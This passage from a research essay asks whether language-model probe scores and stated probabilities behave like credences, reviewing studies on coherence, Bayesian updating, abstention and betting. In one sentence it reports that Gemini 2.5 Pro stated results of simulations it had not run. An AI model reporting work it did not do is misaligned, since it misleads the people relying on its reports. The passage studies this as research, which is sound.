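| Given x, P | 0.900, 0.040, 0.060 | 0.924, 0.025, 0.051 |

The distance in this example is 0.017. In the experiments, the median model had a median distance of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. The scores were almost never exactly coherent, but small changes were usually enough to make them so.

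### What the small distances mean

Under the three-valued rule, the "true" score for "Given x, P" should equal the probability that x and P are both true, not the conditional probability of P given x. Suppose the chance of dark clouds is 0.4, the chance of rain is 0.3 and the chance of both is 0.24. The probability of rain given dark clouds is 0.24/0.4, or 0.6, but the "true" score for "Given dark clouds, rain" should be 0.24. A probe that returned 0.6 would break the first condition, because 0.6 is more than the 0.3 chance of rain. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their score isn't algebraically the same as a conditional probability. They use it because they want a shift from "true" to "neither" to count as a loss of support for P.

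A probe could also pass this test without using x. If it gave "Given x, P" the same scores as P in the example (0.98, 0.01 and 0.01), all four conditions would hold exactly. The training labels favor something close to this, because "Given x, P" has the same label as P unless x is false, and the test leaves out every x that the probe classifies as false. The small distances may therefore show mainly that two probes score P similarly. Measuring the distance for a probe given only P would be a useful control.

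Pairs of scores can also be coherent when the whole set isn't. Suppose a model gives Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia a probability of 0.5 each as Agadir's location, and treats the three locations as mutually exclusive. Any two of these probabilities are coherent, but all three add up to 1.5. Dies and colleagues point out that they tested only pairs. Their data include negated statements, but they didn't check whether the scores for a statement and its negation are coherent.

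They also tried a second method, which scores sentences of the form "x and P" and derives a proper conditional probability by division. The estimates changed when they reversed the order to "P and x". The two sentences are equivalent, and each order had its own trained probe. They attribute the change to the wording rather than to a belief that depends on order.

A support vector machine's scores were about as far from coherence as sAwMIL's, but those of a three-class mass-mean probe were generally further, especially for cities and word meanings. The models were the same, so the additional incoherence came from the probe. Dies and colleagues think the mass-mean method is poorly suited to three classes because adding statements labelled "neither" shifts the averages it depends on.

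They describe these scores as estimates of a model's support for a statement, and say that calibration doesn't establish that the scores match a unique underlying credence.

### Do stable scores predict stable answers?

Dies and colleagues used the conditional scores to measure the stability of each belief P, which is the share of the statements x for which the "true" score of "Given x, P" stays above the model's threshold for belief. Average stability in the median model was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

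Nearly all of these pairs combine unrelated facts, such as the locations of two different cities. Assuming that Surat is in India shouldn't change anyone's confidence that Oslo is in Norway. Stability therefore mostly measures how well a score withstands irrelevant text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) had already found that contexts that shouldn't affect a statement's truth can still change its probe score. (A score for "Given x, P" also differs from the score P would get after the model had learned x.)

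To see whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues matched beliefs that had nearly equal "true" scores but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with messages such as "Are you sure about that?" After each challenge, they measured how much the probability of the original answer had changed, in either direction.

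The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for word meanings. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely above zero in 11, and was entirely below zero in one. For Llama-3.1-8B on word meanings, for example, the estimate was 0.061, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.17.

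This is modest evidence that the conditional scores carry information about behaviour that the ordinary scores lack. It is weaker evidence that they measure conditional credence, because a model whose answers change easily in response to irrelevant text may also change them easily when a user keeps asking whether it is sure.

### Coherence of stated probabilities

Models' stated probabilities vary far more in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, treated the answers as prices, and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, the answers for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the answer for the combined range was 0.8167. Buying a ticket on each of the two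 ranges and selling one on the combined range earns 3.3 cents on three one-dollar tickets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar.

The average guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. A profit of 0.2 cents means that changing each probability by at most 0.002 would make the whole set coherent. The probe scores for cities were farther from coherent, at 0.015, but the questions differ too much for this comparison to show that stated probabilities are more coherent than probe scores.

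GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence depended heavily on the prompt. One of the largest increases came from adding a remark in which the user guessed a probability of around 70% from gut feeling and admitted knowing little about forecasting. Asking all 14 questions at once reduced the incoherence almost to zero.

How researchers read a model's confidence can affect coherence as much as the prompt does. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, compared two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and exactly one label applied. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it didn't, which gave 480 pairs of opposite claims.

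| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs where both claims got "yes" | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs where both claims got "no" | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The probabilities Qwen stated for a claim and its negation added up to within 0.1 of 1 in all but 11.9% of pairs, but the exceptions were large. On average, its stated probabilities added up to more than 1 and its token probabilities to less than 1. Because the two readouts err in opposite directions, at least part of the incoherence must come from the readouts. Similarly, if a probe's scores for a claim and its negation add up to 1.2, the model may be incoherent, or the probe may be misreading a coherent model.

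Jev's results also show why middling scores matter. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and the sum was off by only 0.018 on average for confident scores but by 0.142 for middling ones. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so its fairly good coherence over negation didn't extend to larger sets of claims.

### Sentences about their own scores

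Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can score every sentence correctly. Consider the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence is below 0.5." If the score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score high. If the score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score low. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences.

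Graded scores solve a simpler version of the problem. If "This sentence is not true" has a score of x, the negation law implies that x = 1 − x, so a score of 0.5 is consistent. But no score is consistent for the sentence that says its own score is below 0.5. Jansma also tested a simple probe for Qwen3.5-4B on such sentences. The probe had correctly classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences, but its scores for the self-referring ones followed no clear pattern.

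The argument rules out a perfect truth detector, but it gives little reason to doubt that probes measure credences. A credence can be wrong, and a model that doesn't know what the probe will return can reasonably be unsure about the sentence. The sentence "Jackson's credence in this sentence is below 0.5" creates the same puzzle for a person, and it doesn't show that Jackson has no credences.

### How much incoherence is too much?

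People's probabilities are incoherent too. Li, He and Li interpret their results using support theory, a psychological account which predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but those for three or more mutually exclusive possibilities add up to more than 1. Jev shows the same pattern. If people have credences despite this incoherence, exact coherence is too strict a requirement for language models.

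There must be some limit, though, to how far degrees of belief can depart from the laws of probability. Part of being confident that Agadir is in Morocco is doubting that it isn't. If a model's scores for a claim and its negation were unrelated, it would be hard to see how either score could be a degree of belief.

One way to judge the size of a violation is by the decisions it leaves unclear. Suppose a probe gives 0.80 to a claim and 0.26 to its negation. The first score implies a credence of 0.80 in the claim, and the second implies 0.74. At either credence, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true is worth buying for 50 cents, so the incoherence matters only for prices between 74 and 80 cents. But in one of Li, He and Li's categories, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for a claim and 0.42 for its negation. These imply credences of 0.11 and 0.58, so at any price between 11 and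 58 cents, whether to buy the ticket depends on which credence is used. It makes little sense to call either number the model's credence unless the model's behaviour clearly favours one.

The pattern of violations matters as well as their size. If a probe's scores are always 0.05 too high, a researcher can restore coherence over negation by subtracting 0.05, but no such correction will work if the errors vary unpredictably from claim to claim. If the scores disagree only when the model plays different roles, they may not be incoherent. Andrews recommends testing coherence within a single role, because it isn't clear that probabilities given in different roles should agree.

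A person who notices that her credences conflict will often revise them. GPT-OSS-120B may have done something similar when it answered all 14 questions together with near-perfect coherence, or it may simply have made its written numbers add up. Probes could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could put a claim and its negation in the same prompt, without asking for any probabilities, and check whether their middling probe scores move closer to a sum of 1. If they did, the model's adjusting its written numbers couldn't explain the change.

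## Whether probe scores respond to evidence as credences should

A probe's scores could obey the laws of probability and still not respond to what the model reads, whereas credences have to respond to evidence. Someone who learns that shops in Agadir price everything in dirhams, the currency of Morocco, should become more confident that the city is in Morocco, by an amount that Bayes' rule determines.

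### One update, with numbers

For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, Bayes' rule in odds form is:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, now for a piece of evidence instead of an activation.

Suppose someone's credence that Agadir is in Morocco is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. She then reads a student's essay that places Agadir in Algeria. She thinks the student had a 10% chance of writing this if Agadir is in Morocco, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, so her new odds are 1 to 1 and her new credence is 0.50.

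Her log-odds have fallen from 1.39 to 0. Evidence of this strength should lower anyone's log-odds by 1.39, wherever they start. If a probe's weighted sum z tracks the log-odds of a model's credence, two independent essays of this kind should move z twice as far as one. Researchers can check this even if the probe's penalty has stretched or shrunk the scale of z.

### Expecting to change one's mind

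Before she opens the essay, she can work out what it might do to her credence. The chance that it places Agadir in Algeria is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.16, and her credence would then be 0.50. Otherwise, with a chance of 0.84, her credence would rise to 0.857. The average is 0.16 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.857, or 0.80, which is her present credence. In general:

expected future credence = present credence

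Before a person reads an essay, her credence in a claim should equal the average credence she expects to have after reading it. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If she expected the essay to raise her credence on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

The average uses her own probabilities, so someone who knows more may be able to predict whether her credence will rise or fall. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests models' stated probabilities against a version of the requirement, and notes that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that violate it.

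### Conditional sentences, suppositions and learning

A probe score for a sentence of the form "Given x, P" can look like a response to the evidence x, but it measures an attitude to the whole conditional sentence. Someone can accept such a sentence without changing their confidence in P. For example, someone who is sure that shops in Agadir use dirhams can accept "If shops in Agadir use Algerian dinars, Agadir is in Algeria" and remain just as confident that Agadir is in Morocco.

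Supposing something is different from learning it. A woman may be confident that if her friends are planning a surprise party for her, she knows nothing about it. If she learns about the party, she can't stay confident that she is unaware of it.

When a model reads a sentence in a prompt, its evidence is that the prompt contains the sentence. Someone may have written it because it is true, because they were mistaken or because they were telling a story. How much the model's credence should change depends on how likely each of these explanations is, so a small response to a false sentence may be right.

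### Where the right credences are known

In some experiments, researchers can compute the right credences exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

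Their simplest example repeats three steps: emit 0, emit 1, then emit 0 or 1 at random. Let η be the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the chances that the process emits token x while moving from one given state to another. After the observer sees x:

new η = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

This applies Bayes' rule and then moves the process forward one step. Here is what an ideal observer would believe about the coming step:

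| Tokens seen | "Emit 0" | "Emit 1" | "Emit at random" | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows show the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs about the process. The next token's probability therefore can't distinguish those beliefs, though an activation might.

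Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. They computed the right probabilities for every input, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to those probabilities. The right probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map recovered the same fractal from the activations. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the probabilities among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

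A second process had 36 belief states, many with the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full pattern, so the researchers combined all of them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention could build this pattern and notes that recurrent networks contain it too.

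So training a network only to predict tokens can give it graded, linearly readable probabilities that change correctly as evidence arrives. But we can't assume that a large language model has such a probability for a claim about Agadir. Shai and colleagues chose the process that generated their data, so they could label each activation with the right probability. Nobody can compute what credence a reader of the internet should have about Agadir. Their processes also had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A process that generated natural language would have more states than an activation has dimensions, so a model would have to compress its beliefs. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformer uses the decoded probabilities to update.

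Most importantly, these probabilities are about whatever is producing the text, which includes the writer's opinions when people produce it. After a page by an astrologer, a good predictor should assign a high probability to the claim that the writer believes in astrology, but not to the claim that astrology works.

### Tests on outputs: does confidence follow the evidence?

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) added different kinds of passages to questions and recorded the stated confidence of two older OpenAI models. The table shows GPT-4o's results on science questions.

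| Added passage | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Supports the right answer | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Reaches the right answer by luck or vague memory | 0.902 | 88% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 70% |
| Supports a wrong answer | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Supports both | 0.977 | 90.5% |

Confidence rose with good evidence, as it should, but it also fell after an irrelevant passage, which should have made no difference. The result for misleading passages is harder to interpret because the model's stated confidence applies to whatever answer it gives. If its answer changes from "mitochondria" at 0.9 to "chloroplasts" at 0.8, its stated confidence has hardly changed, but its credence in "mitochondria" has fallen sharply. A test of updating therefore has to measure confidence in the same claim before and after the model reads the passage.

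*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures whether a model's log-odds change by the right relative amounts in response to evidence. Its Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these changes and the ones Bayes' rule requires. Across five families of models trained only to predict text, the token probabilities of larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely.

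He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the expected-credence requirement. Six models reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, and another model rated how strongly each step supported a claim. The researchers then fitted a line:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

M should be zero, because a belief alone shouldn't predict how it will change next. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so the models' reasoning tended to move their beliefs further towards the side they already favoured.

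Forecasts were less accurate where M was further from zero, which counts against the explanation that M is positive because good reasoning corrects initial underconfidence. Such correction could make M positive because, if a model initially gives 0.7 to events that happen 90% of the time, good reasoning will usually raise that probability.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds that reasoning models make the opposite mistake and overreact to new experimental data, compared with a rational agent. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), models repeatedly received their own sampled answers to multiple-choice questions. Their predictions drifted at first and then settled, whereas a Bayesian's wouldn't drift on average. So even if a model has a credence, its first answer may not be the best measure of it.

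### Tests on outputs: do updates match Bayesian posteriors?

A posterior is a probability after an update. Researchers can compare a model's stated posterior with one that follows from the model's own numbers, or with one calculated independently.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, made the first comparison, between the posterior a model states and the one its stated prior and likelihoods imply. Suppose a model states a credence of 0.80 about Agadir and gives the same likelihoods as the reader of the essay, 0.1 and 0.4. These numbers imply a posterior of 0.50, so a model that states 0.65 has departed from Bayes' rule. The models' updates were nearly Bayesian when evidence was presented in some ways, but in other cases the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. That rule often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

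Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong somewhere. In the example, 0.1 and 0.4 might be poor guesses about the student, and 0.65 might reflect a better estimate of how often essays get such things wrong. A departure from Bayes' rule could therefore mean that the model updates badly, or only that it doesn't rely on the likelihoods it states.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, made the second comparison with invented worlds of eight protein classes and six experiments. The prompt contained the prior probabilities and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. Without written reasoning, none of five models stated accurate posteriors, although the newer ones often identified the most likely protein. With reasoning, the newer models' posteriors were nearly exact. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5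 Pro reported the results of simulations it hadn't run. When it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the right posterior.

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with posteriors that models had to infer from data. Leading models with reasoning were perfect on the simplest problems but made more mistakes as the number of relevant features grew. The measured errors shrank when the researchers defined the right posterior by another rule that also fitted the data, so some errors may have come from the models making different assumptions rather than updating badly.

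A model can calculate the correct posterior in writing without having had that degree of confidence beforehand, just as a person can with pencil and paper. A probe applied after the calculation may only be reading the written result. To test whether the model's internal state responds to evidence, researchers have to record the activation before the model writes anything.

### Tests on activations: following an opponent's moves

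Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this while three models played games with hidden information. In one game, the opponent was one of two types, and the prompt described how often each type played A or B. If type 1 plays A 80% of the time and type 2 plays it 40% of the time, each A should raise the log-odds of type 1 by log(0.8/0.4), or 0.69, and each B should lower them by log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10.

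The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the opponent's real type from the activation at the end of the prompt. Early in the game, changes in the probe's log-odds followed Bayes' rule more closely than changes in the models' stated beliefs did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's changes were also about as large as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, their correlation with the Bayesian changes had fallen to less than half its initial value, and they had become too small.

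Among results in large models, this one is the closest to those on hidden Markov processes. A linear predictor given the raw information in the prompt stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the models must have done much of the inference themselves. But the labels were the opponents' real types, so an ideal probe would return an observer's probability. Sobotka and colleagues say that their "beliefs" need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense.

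The later decline is also ambiguous, since the models may have stopped updating properly or the probe may have stopped measuring their updates accurately. After many rounds, the right probability is often close to 0 or 1, and training a probe to classify does very little to make it distinguish 0.99 from 0.999.

### Tests on activations: truth probes before and after a premise

*Truth-value judgment in language models* studies truth probes more directly. Its prompts label a premise "correct" or "incorrect" and then present a hypothesis. Some premises are school science facts, and others describe pictures the model can't see. For example, the premise that children are playing in water supports the hypothesis that the children are wet. The table shows average scores from logistic probes on Llama-2-7B. Hypotheses without a premise averaged about 0.50.

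| Subject | Probe's training data | Supporting premise labelled correct | Same premise labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | No premises | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science | With premises | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Pictures | No premises | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pictures | With premises | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Scores were high after supporting premises and low after contradicting ones. The last column is less encouraging. With science facts, a model may reasonably ignore the label "incorrect" because it has learned that the premise is true. It has no such information about the pictures, so the label should have removed the premise's support. Yet for the probe trained without premises, the average score was slightly higher when the label was "incorrect". Cues in the hypotheses may explain why these scores were above 0.50, but not why the label did not lower them.

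For the science probe trained without premises, replacing the premise with random characters typically moved the score up or down by about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this effect.

An intervention gave better evidence of inference. In Llama-2-13B, the researchers shifted a premise's activations along the truth direction towards falsity without changing its words. Scores for hypotheses the premise supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and scores for hypotheses it contradicted rose. A hypothesis's score therefore depends partly on where the premise's activations lie along this direction, not only on the premise's wording.

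Context can also change the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied the difference between a model's activations when it was about to write a true completion and a false one. In four models, adding a passage usually made this difference larger, and it also changed the direction of the difference. The directions with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. If a fixed probe's score falls after the model reads misinformation, the model may have become less confident, or the truth direction may have turned away from the one the probe uses.

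The probe scores reversed after the chakra conversation, even though it contains almost no evidence that chakras exist and should barely change a reader's credence in them. The conversation does contain strong evidence about what this speaker will assert next, and a model that predicts text should update on that evidence, as the transformers trained on hidden Markov processes did.

An update about the speaker fits the role-play explanation that Lampinen and colleagues prefer. It would also explain why the scores moved partway back when the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras. The scores hardly changed in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, perhaps because smaller models adapt less to a conversation.

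### Telling an update from a reaction to words

A better test would use evidence of known strength that never mentions the claim. Suppose the left urn contains 80% red balls and the right urn 40%. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws balls from it, replacing each one. The model reads a description of the draws, followed by the statement "The chosen urn is the left one", and a researcher applies a truth probe to the model's activations for that statement. She should train the probe beforehand on plain statements only, because examples with urns and draws could teach the probe itself to update on the evidence.

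| Added to the prompt | Right change in log-odds | Change if the probe reacts to words |
|---|---|---|
| One red ball | +0.69 | Little or none |
| Three red balls from separate draws | +2.08 | Depends on how often "red" appears |
| Three reports of the same red ball | +0.69 | Same as for three separate draws |
| A random phrase generator prints "the left urn" | 0 | Rise |
| A witness who is right 80% of the time denies that it is the left urn | −1.39 | Rise, or too small a fall |

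In half of the prompts, she would swap the contents of the urns. In those prompts, the sentence "The first ball is red" should lower the score by as much as it raises it in the others. A probe that merely associates "red" with "left" would fail this check.

The layer at which the score starts to move can help show whether the probe is reading something the model inferred or a copy of something stated in the prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested for copying with a task in which the model had to infer the truth. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and worked only in later layers. With the urns, a score that moved correctly only after the first few layers would fit a model that has to combine the draw with the urns' contents.

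Passing these checks would show that the score follows the evidence, but an observer's estimate of the truth should follow it too. The researcher can use the model's mistakes to distinguish that estimate from the model's credence. Models that answer without written reasoning often state the wrong posterior, so she could look for one that consistently counts each red ball twice, both in its answers and in the bets it accepts. A probe that measures this model's credence should move by 1.39 for each red ball, while one that gives the best estimate of the truth should move by 0.69. Because the probe's scale may be wrong, she would first set it using claims where the model updates correctly.

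## Whether the measured confidence guides the model's decisions

A probe score could follow the evidence perfectly and still measure something that doesn't affect the model's decisions. If the imaginary model's credence that Agadir is in Morocco is 0.80, it should accept a bet on Morocco at some odds and refuse it at others. The last of the five tests is whether the score predicts and influences choices like these.

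### From a credence to a choice

Suppose a model can answer a question or abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's credence in its answer is c, answering has an expected value of c − λ(1 − c), which is positive when:

c > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should therefore answer with a credence above 0.5 if the penalty is 1 point, above 0.91 if it is 10, and above 0.99 if it is 100. Put the other way round, the largest penalty it should risk equals its odds, c / (1 − c). The four readouts for Agadir then make different predictions:

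| Readout | Value | Largest penalty worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 1.6 points |
| Sample agreement | 0.70 | 2.3 points |
| Probe score | 0.80 | 4 points |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 19 points |

A researcher could raise the penalty step by step and see where the model stops answering. If it stops at about 4 points, the probe score is the best predictor of its behaviour.

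### Why one choice can't separate credence from utility

This calculation assumes that the model gives lost and gained points equal weight. If it gives a lost point k times the weight of a gained one, it answers when c / (1 − c) is above kλ. A model that stops answering when the penalty λ reaches 4 then has a credence of 0.80 if k is 1, 0.67 if k is 0.5, and 0.89 if k is 2. A single refusal shows only that the odds, c / (1 − c), are below kλ.

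Offering a bet on the opposite claim helps. Suppose each bet wins 1 point, and the model risks at most λ₁ points on "Agadir is in Morocco" and λ₂ on "Agadir is not in Morocco". Then:

λ₁ = odds / k and λ₂ = 1 / (odds × k)

odds = √(λ₁ / λ₂) and k = 1 / √(λ₁λ₂)

A model that risks up to 4 points on the first bet and 1 on the second has odds of 2, a credence of 0.67, and a k of 0.5. As with the bets on rain, this works only if a point is worth the same to the model whichever claim is true.

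In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate how heavily models weigh different medical errors. They treat a model's stated probability of disease as its credence and find the weights that best explain its decisions. If a model diagnoses a disease whenever its stated probability is at least 20%, it seems to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if its credence is really 40% when it states 20%, it treats a missed case as only 1.5 times as bad. Asking the model about its priorities doesn't solve this problem, because every model they tested struggled to describe the weights that explained its own decisions.

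### When models decline to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), Google DeepMind researchers studied abstention in four phases. In the first, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers measured its confidence as the token probability of its chosen option after temperature scaling.

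In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions. They then fitted a curve:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain when its first-phase confidence was about 77%. Around this threshold, raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. The option to abstain can't have influenced this confidence, because the model hadn't yet seen that option.

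If the scaled token probability is GPT-4o's credence, a threshold of 77% means it treats a mistake as about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good. But the second-phase prompt also included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. A model that believed this should have become less confident in every option, so the high threshold may partly reflect lower credences.

The third phase tested causation in Gemma 3 27B. From questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers selected 25 with a high margin and 25 with a low one:

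margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

The researchers subtracted the average activation for the low-margin questions from the average for the high-margin ones, then steered the model on 500 other questions by adding or subtracting multiples of this difference vector. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

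The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test how steering had this effect. Steering could have acted through the margin or through the policy, the curve that relates the best answer's probability to the chance of abstaining. The margin's share is the effect of steering on the margin, multiplied by the effect of the margin on abstention, divided by the total effect. That share was −0.55 / −0.82, or 67.1%, compared with 26.2% for the policy. The researchers concluded that steering worked mainly by changing confidence.

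The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but that state need not be a credence. The probability of abstaining, which is part of the margin, averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group, so the vector points partly away from abstaining. The mediation analysis has the same problem. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. A change in its willingness to answer would also have affected abstention through the margin, even if its credences had stayed the same.

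The researchers also didn't build this vector from true and false statements, so it isn't a truth probe's direction. Kumaran's later experiments on Gemma 4 used separate directions for token probability and stated confidence. However, stated confidence may partly measure commitment to an answer.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far more cautious than the instruction required. When its measured confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. It may have applied the instruction loosely, or its credence may have been lower than the scaled token probability.

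The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before its answer. The probes predicted both token probability and stated confidence fairly well, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any information about correctness that they added to the two confidence measures didn't help predict abstention (0.51). A correctness probe would therefore have been a poor guide to this model's decisions.

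### Pushing along a truth direction

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark changed the activations of Llama-2 models along a truth direction while the models processed statements. This made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Mass-mean probes classified statements about as well as other probes, but changing activations along their directions affected the models' outputs more.

Later experiments by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, by Sadeghi and Becker, and in *Truth-value judgment in language models* also changed models' outputs or probe scores by steering along truth directions. So models use information along these directions. But a state that controls only whether a model writes "TRUE" or "FALSE" could be an all-or-nothing verdict or a rule for labelling statements. A credence should also affect bets and advice, but these experiments didn't vary the stakes.

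### Do models act on the confidence they state?

Experiments that vary the stakes have mostly used models' outputs, and their results conflict. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. Stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is right, because the stakes aren't evidence about the answer. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, and its decisions followed the threshold rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

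Answering with a credence of 0.67 despite a penalty of 100 makes sense only if a lost point matters no more than about a fiftieth as much as a gained one. This is possible, since the points are only words in a prompt. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a model's real credence may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. But that credence would have to be above 0.99 to justify answering at that penalty, on questions the models often got wrong.

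In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events, then offered them bets at odds taken from Metaculus, a forecasting site. A bettor who wants to make money should back an event if her credence in it is higher than the probability implied by the odds, and bet against it otherwise. Every model chose the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually chose the other side. GPT-4o could do the calculation, since it had always chosen the side with the better odds when betting on a fair coin.

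Updating on the market's probability, which the models saw only when they bet, doesn't easily explain their bets on the wrong side. If a model's credence is 0.9 and the market's probability is 0.6, the model still has a reason to back the event unless it lowers its credence all the way to 0.6. It would then have no reason to bet on either side, but the models' choices weren't random. They picked the same side about 90% of the time when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm.

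In other experiments, models were somewhat more likely to use a search tool, or to give in to a user's challenge, when they were less confident. Across all the experiments, the correlation between a model's calibration and how consistently it acted on its confidence averaged only 0.17, so a model's measured confidence can be well calibrated even if the model doesn't act on it.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. At any given level of accumulated profit, a single confidence threshold predicted nearly all of a model's decisions to accept or decline. However, each reply gave the confidence and then the decision, so the model could make its decision fit the number it had just written. Pal and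 colleagues asked for the two separately.

Barkan and colleagues also worked out the models' utility functions from these thresholds. With u(w) as the utility of a profit of w dollars and p as the threshold at that profit, a model at the threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

They found that utility always rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent. But the formula guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the result is not evidence that the models are rational. They also inferred from thresholds above 0.5 that the models were risk-averse. But the models were overconfident, which could also explain the high thresholds. A model that states 0.8 when its credence is 0.5 would have a high threshold even if it were not averse to risk.

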